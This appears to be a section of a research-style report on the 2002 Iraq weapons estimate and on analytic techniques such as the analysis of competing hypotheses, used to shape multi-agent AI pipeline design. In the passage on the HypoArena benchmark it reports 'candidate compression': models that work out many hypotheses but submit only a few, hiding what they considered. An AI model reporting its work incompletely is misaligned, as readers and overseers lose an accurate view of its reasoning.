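Human analysts can make similar mistakes, and one case is unusually well documented. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded Iraq five months later. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no biological weapons stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed, but about little else.

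Three inquiries explain much of what went wrong. The earliest is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The second is the Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), often called the Silberman-Robb report after its chairmen. It has a long chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*. The third is the CIA's own review by former senior intelligence officers, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*.

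All the investigators knew what had been found in Iraq after the war, which makes it easier to spot the doubts that mattered. The committee's staff tried to offset this by ignoring those findings, as far as they could, until they had analysed the prewar material.

### Three weeks in September

On September 9, 2002, Senator Richard Durbin asked George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the intelligence agencies as a whole, for an estimate on Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence Council, a small body that writes joint assessments, was the integrator. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, four council officers divided the work. One managed the whole estimate and covered nuclear weapons and missiles, one covered chemical weapons and unmanned aircraft, one covered biological weapons, and one helped with regional questions.

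They took much of the text from existing papers and circulated a draft on September 23. Analysts from the agencies discussed it at a single all-day meeting on September 25, and the agency heads approved the estimate on October 1. The council's vice chairman said estimates typically take three to six months. The council also skipped its usual review by outside experts, who the vice chairman thought would only have been "an amen chorus".

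The participants included the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau. Unlike isolated subagents, their analysts could read the draft and argue with one another. But Kerr and colleagues point out that the people who draft an estimate are usually the ones whose earlier work it draws on, so the process adds little independent checking.

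The rush probably made the wording worse without changing the main conclusions. Most analysts told the committee that more time would not have changed their fundamental judgments. One State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment on unmanned aircraft but didn't join the Air Force's dissent, and attributed this to the speed of the process.

### What readers saw

The estimate was 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, and began with a summary called the key judgments, which is as far as many readers get. The key judgments stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". CIA analysts later told the committee that the sentence should have begun with "we judge" or "we assess", because that would have matched the full text better.

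The 2002 estimate acknowledged on page 13 that analysts knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. *Case Study* notes that the estimate had already stated twice before that page that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

The public received a separate White Paper, which the White House had requested in May, before anyone had asked for the estimate. The council worked on both in parallel, and more qualifications disappeared when officials tried to make them agree. The table compares the two versions.

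| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Hidden programmes | The agencies "judge" that they see only a portion of Iraq's efforts | Iraq "hides large portions" of them |
| Aluminum tubes | Most analysts see "compelling evidence" of uranium enrichment; the Energy Department thinks the tubes are probably not for the nuclear programme | Most specialists think the tubes are for enrichment; "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
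| Unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological weapons; the Air Force considers other missions more likely | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |

The changes in the first two rows removed uncertainty, and those in the last two made dissent less visible. The White Paper's readers could not tell that "some" included the government's main nuclear experts, or that the Air Force, which had the most expertise on unmanned aircraft, disagreed with "most analysts".

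### Dissenting notes

US intelligence estimates have a formal place for dissent. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates office from 1952 to 1967, explained that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence. The agency heads could not outvote the director, but they could explain their own view in a footnote.

The system partly worked in 2002, in that the classified estimate included dissents from the majority view. The State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme appeared at the end of the key judgments, and the Energy Department's view of the tubes appeared in brackets straight after the majority's.

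A missing dissent doesn't prove that the integrator removed it. Two analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, believed that a council officer had deliberately left out their lower estimate of Iraq's chemical stocks. According to *Case Study*, the centre had several chances to add a dissent through the DIA but never did.

Better treatment of dissent would still have left some of the worst errors in place. The main dissents concerned the nuclear programme, the tubes and the unmanned aircraft, and none challenged the claim that Iraq had biological weapons.

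### Layering

The Senate Intelligence Committee uses the term "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, without much new intelligence. This is a legitimate method, but it becomes misleading if analysts don't carry forward the uncertainty of the earlier judgments. The committee traced one example through three steps:

1. Analysts thought that a certain type of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
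2. Largely because of such a truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely because of this judgment, they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and had up to 500 metric tons of chemical agent, much of it added in the last year.

Suppose the first inference had a 60% chance of being right, and each of the two later ones had a 70% chance if the one before it was right. The chance that all three were right would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 29%. The agencies gave no such figures, and they had some other grounds for suspicion. A reader who saw only the last step would not know how much it depended on the inference about the truck. After the war, the agency that analyses satellite images concluded that the activity was unrelated to chemical weapons.

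Layering closely matches lost uncertainty, but it can also involve anchoring. The estimate built on twelve earlier joint assessments, and *Case Study* describes how repetition turned uncertain judgments into a baseline that few people questioned. The record doesn't show which failure mattered more. Analysts who don't know an old judgment is uncertain will trust it too much even without anchoring, and those who are anchored may trust it even when its doubts are clearly stated. Separating the two would have required giving analysts the same judgments with the doubts restored.

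Layering also occurred across subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little of a chemical programme. They moved away from that view after new reports on biological weapons, nearly all from one man, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. This inference is reasonable, but anyone who then treated the chemical and biological judgments as separate signs of Iraq's intentions would have counted the biological reports twice.

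### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. That service passed his account to the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence branch, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The service didn't let American officers question him directly until 2004. After questioning him, they concluded that he had made his story up.

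His story passed through several handoffs with little checking. The DIA branch saw itself as a mere "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, but that didn't establish whether he had seen what he described. The estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that he was reliable.

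The estimate also attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources. There were three besides Curveball, but each had supplied a single report. The DIA warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts used it in the estimate.

This is double counting in a looser sense than in the factory leak, because Curveball kept adding details, so his reports were not copies. The CIA's specialists knew that he was the main source, but readers of the estimate could mistake his reports for broad support. In other cases, analysts could make the same mistake. According to Kerr and colleagues, US reports often described the same source in different ways, so one source seemed to be several people.

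Lost uncertainty and double counting are hard to separate here. The words "multiple sources" and "credible" hid the fact that there were few sources and that the main one was doubtful. Correcting only the number of sources would have left readers relying on one witness described as credible, which might still have been enough to convince them.

Some of the apparent confirmation was also weak. Satellite images showed buildings where Curveball had said they were, but a CIA officer objected that this proved only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. The images had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the buildings would exist whether or not he was lying about what went on inside them.

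Doubts about Curveball grew after the estimate appeared. At a CIA meeting in December 2002, the same officer argued that nobody should rely on him, while a biological weapons analyst defended him. *Case Study* reports that the official who had called the meeting wrote a summary that listed the reasons to believe Curveball and played down the doubts. Officials remember differently how far the warnings travelled, but they did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003. Lost uncertainty and lost dissent overlap here, because the missing doubt about the source was also one officer's objection to the prevailing view.

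### The aluminum tubes

In 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA and DIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those Iraq had used in such rockets in 1996. The Energy Department had published these dimensions in August 2001, but the Army centre's rocket analysts said they hadn't known them when they judged the tubes unsuitable for rockets. The centre's opinion made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

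The State and Energy Departments dissented openly, but a finding that supported their conclusion never reached some of the people who needed it. Part of the CIA's confidence came from the Army centre's mistake, so the two were not fully independent judges of whether the tubes suited rockets, although they may have appeared to be.

At the September meeting, the agencies that intercept communications and analyse satellite images sided with the CIA and DIA, making it four agencies against two. An official complained to the commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, whatever the subject. Weighting the votes by expertise would not have been safe either, because the Army centre, the official expert on rockets, was badly wrong.

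"Most agencies" also hid a conflict over reasons. On whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the views were as follows:

- The CIA and DIA said yes because of the tubes, and would not have reached this conclusion without them.
- The Energy Department said yes because of other evidence, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports about uranium from Africa. It thought that the tubes were probably for rockets.
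- The State Department's bureau said no.

A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of the other evidence would have had no grounds left to conclude that Iraq had a nuclear programme. Yet the agencies' verdicts were nearly unanimous. The medical specialists' agreement had the same problem, because they reached the same answer by incompatible rules.

The Energy Department may have withheld part of its dissent too. Its analyst denied any political pressure but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" against the nuclear judgment. The uranium reports later turned out to be based on forged documents.

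### Evidence that could not count against the weapons

In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than the agencies had thought. Analysts were determined not to be fooled again. They assumed that Iraq still had weapons and treated contrary evidence as deception. They dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story". When satellite images showed a wall across a route that Curveball's mobile facilities supposedly used, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead them.

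One CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless searches for mobile facilities as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. A fruitless search can be weak evidence against the weapons' existence, but it can't make them more likely to exist. Suppose the probability that Iraq has them is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and that a search would miss them 80% of the time. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds by 0.8 and lowers the probability to about 76%. If the weapons are so well hidden that every search would miss them, the probability stays at 80%.

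Anchoring plausibly describes the analysts' reasoning, but no one can run an order-swap test on the estimate. Iraq's past deceptions were real evidence, so analysts were right to start with some suspicion. Their handling of later information is better evidence of anchoring, because they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons and set aside facts that didn't fit.

The Senate Intelligence Committee calls the problem "group think", meaning that people conform to what they take to be the group's consensus. If so, the problem was partly that analysts withheld dissent. But analysts who shared the same memory of 1991 could have reached the same presumption separately, without pressure to conform, and the final text would look much the same.

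The presumption also affected what the agencies looked for. They asked collectors of human intelligence to find out where Iraq's weapons were and how many it was making, but never whether it had any. An integrator makes the same mistake if it asks five subagents how the leak caused the illness rather than whether it did.

### Other explanations

Poor collection explains much of the failure. The agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes after 1998, and only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of the decisions to abandon them. Better handling of the reports could not have filled these gaps. But thin evidence should have led to a less certain estimate, so it doesn't explain the unqualified statements in the key judgments.

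Political pressure is a more disputed explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) points to the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, a separate intelligence operation at the Pentagon, the speed of the estimate and its many dissents. It concludes that the shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Two of these signs are weak, because the deadline followed a request from Congress and the many dissents could mean that agencies felt free to disagree.

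Neither the committee nor the commission found that pressure had changed the judgments on weapons. But both relied heavily on what analysts told them, and people may not notice or admit such influence. Kerr and colleagues note that officials also pressed analysts to find links between Iraq and al-Qaida, but the agencies maintained that the two had no operational relationship. On weapons, by contrast, officials and analysts already agreed, so pressure could have reinforced the analysts' view without changing it.

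A later Senate committee report found that some of the Bush administration's claims about Iraq's weapons went beyond what the intelligence agencies had concluded, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. An integrator can't prevent errors in how officials use the intelligence.

A careful reading of the evidence might still have led to a wrong answer, though a less certain one. Kerr and colleagues doubt that re-examining the assumptions would have changed such long-held judgments. The WMD Commission accepts that suspicion was reasonable but thinks the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they didn't know. That might have meant writing that Iraq possibly or probably had chemical and biological weapons.

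The nuclear judgment is different, because a better reading of the evidence could have changed it. The commission thinks an even-handed assessment would have found the tubes more likely to be for rockets. Without the tubes, the CIA and DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

### From analysts to subagents

The case shows that capable people can lose doubts and dissents over several handoffs, even in a system with a formal place for dissent. It can't show how often this happens, because investigators studied this estimate after it failed, and layering may be just as common in estimates that turn out to be right. One wrong estimate also can't show whether its authors were badly calibrated overall, though the inquiries found that its wording was more certain than the evidence warranted.

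Some of the causes have no direct counterpart in AI systems, because subagents have no careers to protect and no rival agencies. The CIA had the tubes tested without inviting the Energy Department's experts, and one of its analysts told the committee that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The experiments on dissent found that models do abandon correct answers when they see a majority against them, but loyalty to an agency is not the cause.

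Secrecy is a closer match to the AI pipeline, because the CIA kept some doubts about its sources from analysts at other agencies, much as subagents with separate contexts can't see each other's doubts. But a developer can give the integrator access to every transcript, whereas US officers could not make the foreign service hand over Curveball.

AI systems may be worse off in one respect. The Energy Department had knowledge that the CIA lacked, while several subagents running on the same model may have no such specialist among them. But a developer can run an AI system again, which nobody could do with the analysts of 2002. Rerunning it without the equivalent of Curveball's reports, or with the doubts restored to the earlier judgments, would show how much those reports or the loss of those doubts had contributed to the answer.

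## Structured analytic techniques and how they fared in tests

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. CIA officers had promoted such procedures for years before the Iraq estimate, but analysts were free to ignore them. After the failures over Iraq and the September 11 attacks, a 2004 US law required agencies to use what it called alternative analysis, and the techniques became a standard part of training. A developer could add any of them to an integrator's prompt in a few minutes, so it matters whether they work on people and whether anyone has tried them on language models.

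*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes three families of techniques. Analysts use diagnostic techniques, such as the key assumptions check and the analysis of competing hypotheses, to bring out assumptions and arguments. They use contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy and team A/team B, to challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques to look for new scenarios.

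### Four procedures

In a **key assumptions check**, analysts list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold. For each item, they ask why they believe it and what would make it false, then mark the fragile ones. If the integrator is about to blame the factory leak, its list should include "the first patient fell ill after the leak". Checking that would lead it to ask for the two dates that subagents B and E found.

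The **analysis of competing hypotheses** (ACH) comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst. Its current version has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, so that exactly one of them is true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
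5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least inconsistency counts as the most likely.
6. Check how much the result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

In **devil's advocacy**, a person or team makes the best possible case against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe that case. **Team A/team B** suits a question on which analysts already hold two strong views. Each team makes the best case for its view, and then they debate in front of people who can judge the arguments.

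In 1976, in the best-known use of competing teams, the CIA let a panel of outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. The organisers had picked people with a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions, and several of the panel's claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. This kind of debate shows how well each side can argue its case, but a skilled team can argue persuasively for a false conclusion.

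### The factory leak in a matrix

Suppose the only candidates are the leak and a virus. Ratings in ACH usually run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ones count towards the score. An integrator might fill in the matrix like this:

| Evidence | Leak | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| A: press release blames the leak | consistent | inconsistent (−1) |
| B: newspaper blames the leak | consistent | inconsistent (−1) |
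| C: news website blames the leak | consistent | inconsistent (−1) |
| D: water tests find no contamination | inconsistent (−1) | consistent |
| E: weak hint of a link | consistent | neutral |
| Score | −1 | −3 |

The leak hypothesis scores much better than the virus hypothesis, but two of the three marks against the virus come from copies of the press release. None of the eight steps includes a check for whether the rows depend on one another. If the integrator merges A, B and C into one row, both hypotheses score −1.

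Even after the merger, Bayes' rule gives a different answer from the matrix. The earlier figures were a prior probability of 0.2 for the leak and likelihood ratios of 3 for the press release and 1/4 for the water tests. If E's hint has a ratio of 1.5, the odds of a leak are 0.25 × 3 × 1/4 × 1.5 ≈ 0.28, a probability of 22%. Starting from even odds would have given 53%, close to the tie in the matrix. Most of the discrepancy therefore comes from the prior, which the matrix does not include.

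Adding up inconsistencies is less odd than it looks. If the items of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, Bayes' rule can be written with logarithms as

log P(H | e₁, …, eₙ) = log P(H) + log P(e₁ | H) + … + log P(eₙ | H) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every hypothesis. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each item of evidence can only add a penalty, and the hypothesis with the smallest total penalty wins. ACH is a rough version of this sum, with some important differences:

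- It leaves out log P(H), so a rare cause and a common one start level.
- It sets every rating from neutral upwards to zero. E's hint therefore drops out, and so would any number like it. Four independent hints with a ratio of 1.5 should multiply the odds by about five.
- It limits the penalty for any one item. A laboratory result that has a one-in-a-thousand chance under some hypothesis costs it 2 points, the same as two slightly awkward facts.
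- It favours vague hypotheses. "Some other cause" is inconsistent with almost nothing, so it scores close to zero. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that allows for many different observations has to give each of them a low probability.

ACH counts evidence for the leak if the analyst marks it as inconsistent with the virus, as in the first row. It loses supporting evidence when a fact fits one hypothesis well and the other passably, so the critics' common objection that ACH ignores such evidence is only partly true.

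### What ICD 203 requires

ACH is a way of reaching a conclusion. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets standards for the finished report. It ties seven levels of probability to numerical ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
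| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The ranges are wide enough that a chain of inferences can end at very different probabilities. If each of three steps is "likely" given the one before, the probability that all three hold is between 0.55³ ≈ 17% and 0.8³ ≈ 51%, or from "very unlikely" to a "roughly even chance". An analyst who calls the conclusion "likely" because every step was likely repeats the layering mistake of the 2002 estimate.

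Readers also don't necessarily have the official scale in mind. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates what such terms meant to them. On average, they took "likely" to mean 68% and "highly likely" to mean only 77%. The graduates also judged claims labelled with NATO's codes for human sources. They gave a claim from a "completely reliable" source with "completely credible" information an 83% chance of being accurate, and a "possibly true" claim from a source of unknown reliability a 44% chance. On a yes-or-no question, the 44% figure would make such a report weak evidence against its own claim, which is unlikely to be what the person who assigned the code intended.

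ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence in the evidence, and bars analysts from combining the two in one sentence. An integrator might put the probability of the leak at 50% because it has found almost nothing, or because several good investigations point in opposite directions. One new laboratory result should move the first estimate much further than the second.

Analysts must also consider alternative explanations, state whether a major judgment differs from earlier ones, and explain any change. Wording rules help calibration mainly by replacing vague phrases such as "Iraq may have" with probability ranges that can later be compared with what happened, but they can't make a judgment correct.

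### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Researchers have published only about half a dozen experiments on ACH. The most informative is probably the one in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which tested 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used the technique, while the rest worked however they liked.

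The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and 12 facts about the man, such as his age and languages. For each fact, they also knew the percentage of each tribe it applied to. By Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, he most likely belonged to the Conda, the tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%, compared with 31% for the largest tribe.

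| | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

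(The smaller totals leave out analysts whose answers couldn't be assessed.)

ACH made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate, and neither group did much better than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. The neglect of population shares matters in this task because the evidence alone fits two of the tribes about equally well. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its population share measures that fit, and gives about 1.5 for the Conda and 1.6 for the smallest tribe. An analyst who ignored the shares therefore had no good way to choose between them. A problem with equal shares would have suited ACH better.

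Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen added up evidence on both sides, which is more sensible but isn't ACH. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, and a model that followed every step might get different results. Those results would also be subject to every flaw in the counting rule, which most of the analysts avoided by not following it.

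The same analysts also estimated a probability for each of the four tribes. These should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The typical error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. The analysts without a technique did better on both measures, though with groups this small the differences could be due to chance. ACH did help analysts judge how useful each fact was, although this didn't lead to better probabilities. The trained analysts' usefulness ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others.

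A simple arithmetic correction worked better than the technique. The researchers replaced each analyst's four figures with the closest set that adds up to 100%. For someone who had answered 50%, 40%, 30% and 40%, this meant subtracting 15 points from each figure. The correction cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and the ACH group's disadvantage almost disappeared. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts cut the error further, to 9 points.

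Even with these gains, the corrected individual analysts did no better than a person who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe, which would have given an error of 13.5 points. The average of all 50 analysts did beat this baseline. Larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers would not achieve. Most of the reduction in error from averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

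### Uncertain sources, copies and order

The tribe problem gave analysts exact and truthful statistics, which real intelligence seldom provides. Karvetski and Mandel wanted a more realistic test, so they had 227 graduates judge whether the graffiti suspect in each of six cases was a gang member or a street artist. The graduates worked from a background check and statements from two informants of varying reliability. Half used a version of ACH that weighted each rating by the source's credibility and relevance.

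ACH did not improve any measure of consistency. Some cases were mirror images of others, with the two hypotheses swapped, so the probabilities should have been swapped too. They were off by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without (p = 0.051). Among people using ACH, an informant whose claims were no more accurate than a coin toss, and so worthless as evidence, still moved ratings about a third as much as a perfectly reliable one.

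Both groups were far too cautious. After correction for totals above 100%, their probabilities were an average of only 13 points away from 50%. Bayes' rule, applied to their own readings of the codes and terms, would have put the probabilities an average of 33 points away. A technique that encourages more doubt would have made their judgments worse, so overconfidence is not always the main danger.

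Karvetski and Mandel summarise another experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency. ACH therefore seems to give an integrator little protection against double counting, as the matrix for the factory leak would suggest.

Martha Whitesmith tested ACH in 2019 with an intelligence scenario and, according to Karvetski and Mandel, found that it reduced neither order effects nor confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. US government guidance presents ACH as a remedy for one such order effect, giving too much weight to early information. But an analyst who fills in a matrix row by row still reads the evidence in some order, and an early impression can influence each later rating.

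Older tests were slightly more encouraging. Artner and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in a second. They also cite a 2004 study, with just 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people without an intelligence background.

### The critique and the defence

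Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in 2018 that the techniques rest on two oversights, one of which is ignoring that most biases have an opposite. A procedure that pushes every analyst away from overconfidence or from confirming evidence will push some too far, because nobody first checks which analysts have the bias.

Later research with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets supports this. Participants used ready-made matrices to choose between hypotheses, in tasks designed to reveal how they used evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the sources changed, 98% of those who balanced the evidence changed their conclusion, but only a third of those who relied on inconsistent evidence did. The latter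 group had only nine members, but ACH's designers would hope for the opposite result.

The standard layout of the ACH matrix, with evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, may not discourage people from relying only on supporting evidence. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, the reverse layout made people less likely to do this, but the standard one did not.

The second oversight is noise, meaning random variation in judgments that ought to be the same. Breaking a judgment into dozens of small ratings gives analysts more chances to be inconsistent, especially because ACH never defines what makes evidence "consistent" with a hypothesis. One analyst may rate how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, while another rates how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. In the tribe experiment, only 1 of 25 ACH users applied the rating scale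 consistently across the facts, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts for whom Dhami and colleagues could check this.

Defenders reply that accuracy is not the main purpose. Artner and colleagues report that proponents see the techniques as a way to think critically together and to show an analyst's logic to colleagues and readers, who can then challenge it. A reader can dispute a single cell in a matrix, which is much harder to do with a page of prose.

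In each group of 25, 16 people reached a conclusion that demonstrably followed from their notes. The other nine ACH users reached conclusions that their own matrices didn't support. That seems to weaken this defence, because a reader who checked those matrices would not be checking the real reasoning. But the other nine untrained analysts left no working that could be compared with their conclusions, and the 100% match rate for that group leaves them out. The gap between 64% for ACH users and 100% for untrained analysts therefore overstates the difference. A reviewer can also do more about a visible inconsistency than about a conclusion that can't be assessed.

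RAND's own pilot review gives the defence some support. In a small sample of papers from US intelligence agencies, the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, though the logic behind the techniques wasn't always clear. The techniques may not be the cause of the broader range, because analysts may have chosen them for questions that were already more open.

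The evidence gives little reason to expect ACH to produce better probabilities, but some reason to value the record it leaves. Analysts told RAND that the techniques take too long for urgent work. This objection is weaker for AI systems, because a model can fill in a matrix in seconds.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A separate literature on devil's advocacy mostly compares people who play the role with people who sincerely disagree. In experiments published by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, groups produced more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing an appointed devil's advocate. In a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, real disagreement within a group reduced one-sided searching for information more than devil's advocacy did. According to Artner and colleagues, some studies found that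 the technique raised people's confidence in the view they already preferred, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side.

Part of the explanation is social. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that appointed advocates can struggle to argue for what they don't believe, and that colleagues may come to dislike them. An AI agent has no social standing to lose. The review also mentions an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate to human teams and improved their decisions under some conditions.

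Sincere dissent from a subagent is evidence against the majority view, because a subagent is more likely to object when the majority is wrong. An appointed advocate objects whether the majority is right or wrong, so however well it argues, the objection itself has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the facts it brings up can change the odds. If the integrator doesn't know that a subagent was told to disagree, it may mistake the assigned objection for sincere dissent.

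Encouraging agents to voice disagreement they already have avoids this problem. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased what the team gained from discussion. This encouragement can't help when all the agents make the same mistake, because none of them disagrees. An appointed critic may still find the mistake.

### The techniques as skills for language models

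*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test on language models. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases built from scientific papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. A model reads the facts and proposes hypotheses worth investigating. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did this once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, from which they could choose several to apply in sequence. The library included ACH, an assumptions check and devil's advocacy.

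Another model compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and the results were converted into chess-style ratings. Without the techniques, the best model rated about 340 points above the worst. With them, nine models improved and six got worse. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the average change across all 15 models was almost exactly zero.

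That average hides a clear pattern, which appears when the published ratings are averaged by subject:

| Subject | Average change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | +38 | 12 of 15 |
| Financial analysis | +24 | 11 of 15 |
| IT operations | +13 | 10 of 15 |
| Machine learning | −17 | 5 of 15 |
| Social science | −25 | 4 of 15 |
| Biomedical science | −34 | 2 of 15 |

On average, the techniques helped in all three investigative subjects and hurt results in all three scientific ones. One possible reason is that models could submit several hypotheses in the investigative cases but only one in the scientific cases, and techniques that generate alternatives are most useful when the answer can include several. Another is that methods from intelligence work suit accident reports better than biology. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

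Zhong and colleagues also found a failure they call candidate compression. In several of the records they inspected, a model using the techniques worked out a rich set of possibilities but submitted only a narrow selection, so a reader of the final answer would not know it had considered the others. The same kind of loss occurs at a handoff, but here it happened inside one system that had all the material.

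The benchmark is limited evidence about integrators. It measures how good the hypotheses look to a judge, not whether they are true. The judge's ranking of models closely matched the human experts' ranking overall, but much less closely in biomedical science, so the decline there is the least certain. Models chose their own techniques, and the main results don't separate ACH from the other eleven. The version with techniques also involved more steps, so longer processing of any kind may explain some of the change.

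Other direct tests on models are rare. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) proposes a disruptive agent to break up premature agreement among medical agents, which is close to devil's advocacy. The search experiments described earlier, in which agents had to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, tested one ingredient of ACH, with mixed results. When models had to discover a hidden rule from examples, they often didn't try to refute their own hypotheses, even when repeatedly told to, and some added special cases to a failing hypothesis instead of dropping it. Such a model could fill in every cell of an ACH matrix and still favor its first hypothesis.

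## A pipeline design that keeps doubt and dissent visible

Structured techniques did little to improve analysts' accuracy, but they left a record that others could check. Such a record is more useful in an AI system than in an intelligence agency, because the integrator can reopen a source or question a subagent again within minutes. The design below relies on this quick rechecking and combines parts that researchers have mostly tested separately. Nobody has tested the whole design.

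| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind research | Subagents work without seeing one another's findings or the integrator's guess, on different models if possible | Tested on AI agents |
| 2. Structured reports | Each claim comes with its source, likelihood, confidence in the evidence and best alternative | Doubts in words: tested on AI agents. How readers take terms such as "likely": tested on people only. The full template: untested |
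| 3. Claim ledger | An agent groups the claims by original source | Linking numbers to files: tested on AI agents. Grouping by original source inside a pipeline: untested |
| 4. List of disagreements | The integrator lists the conflicts before it writes | Tested on AI agents, as part of larger procedures |
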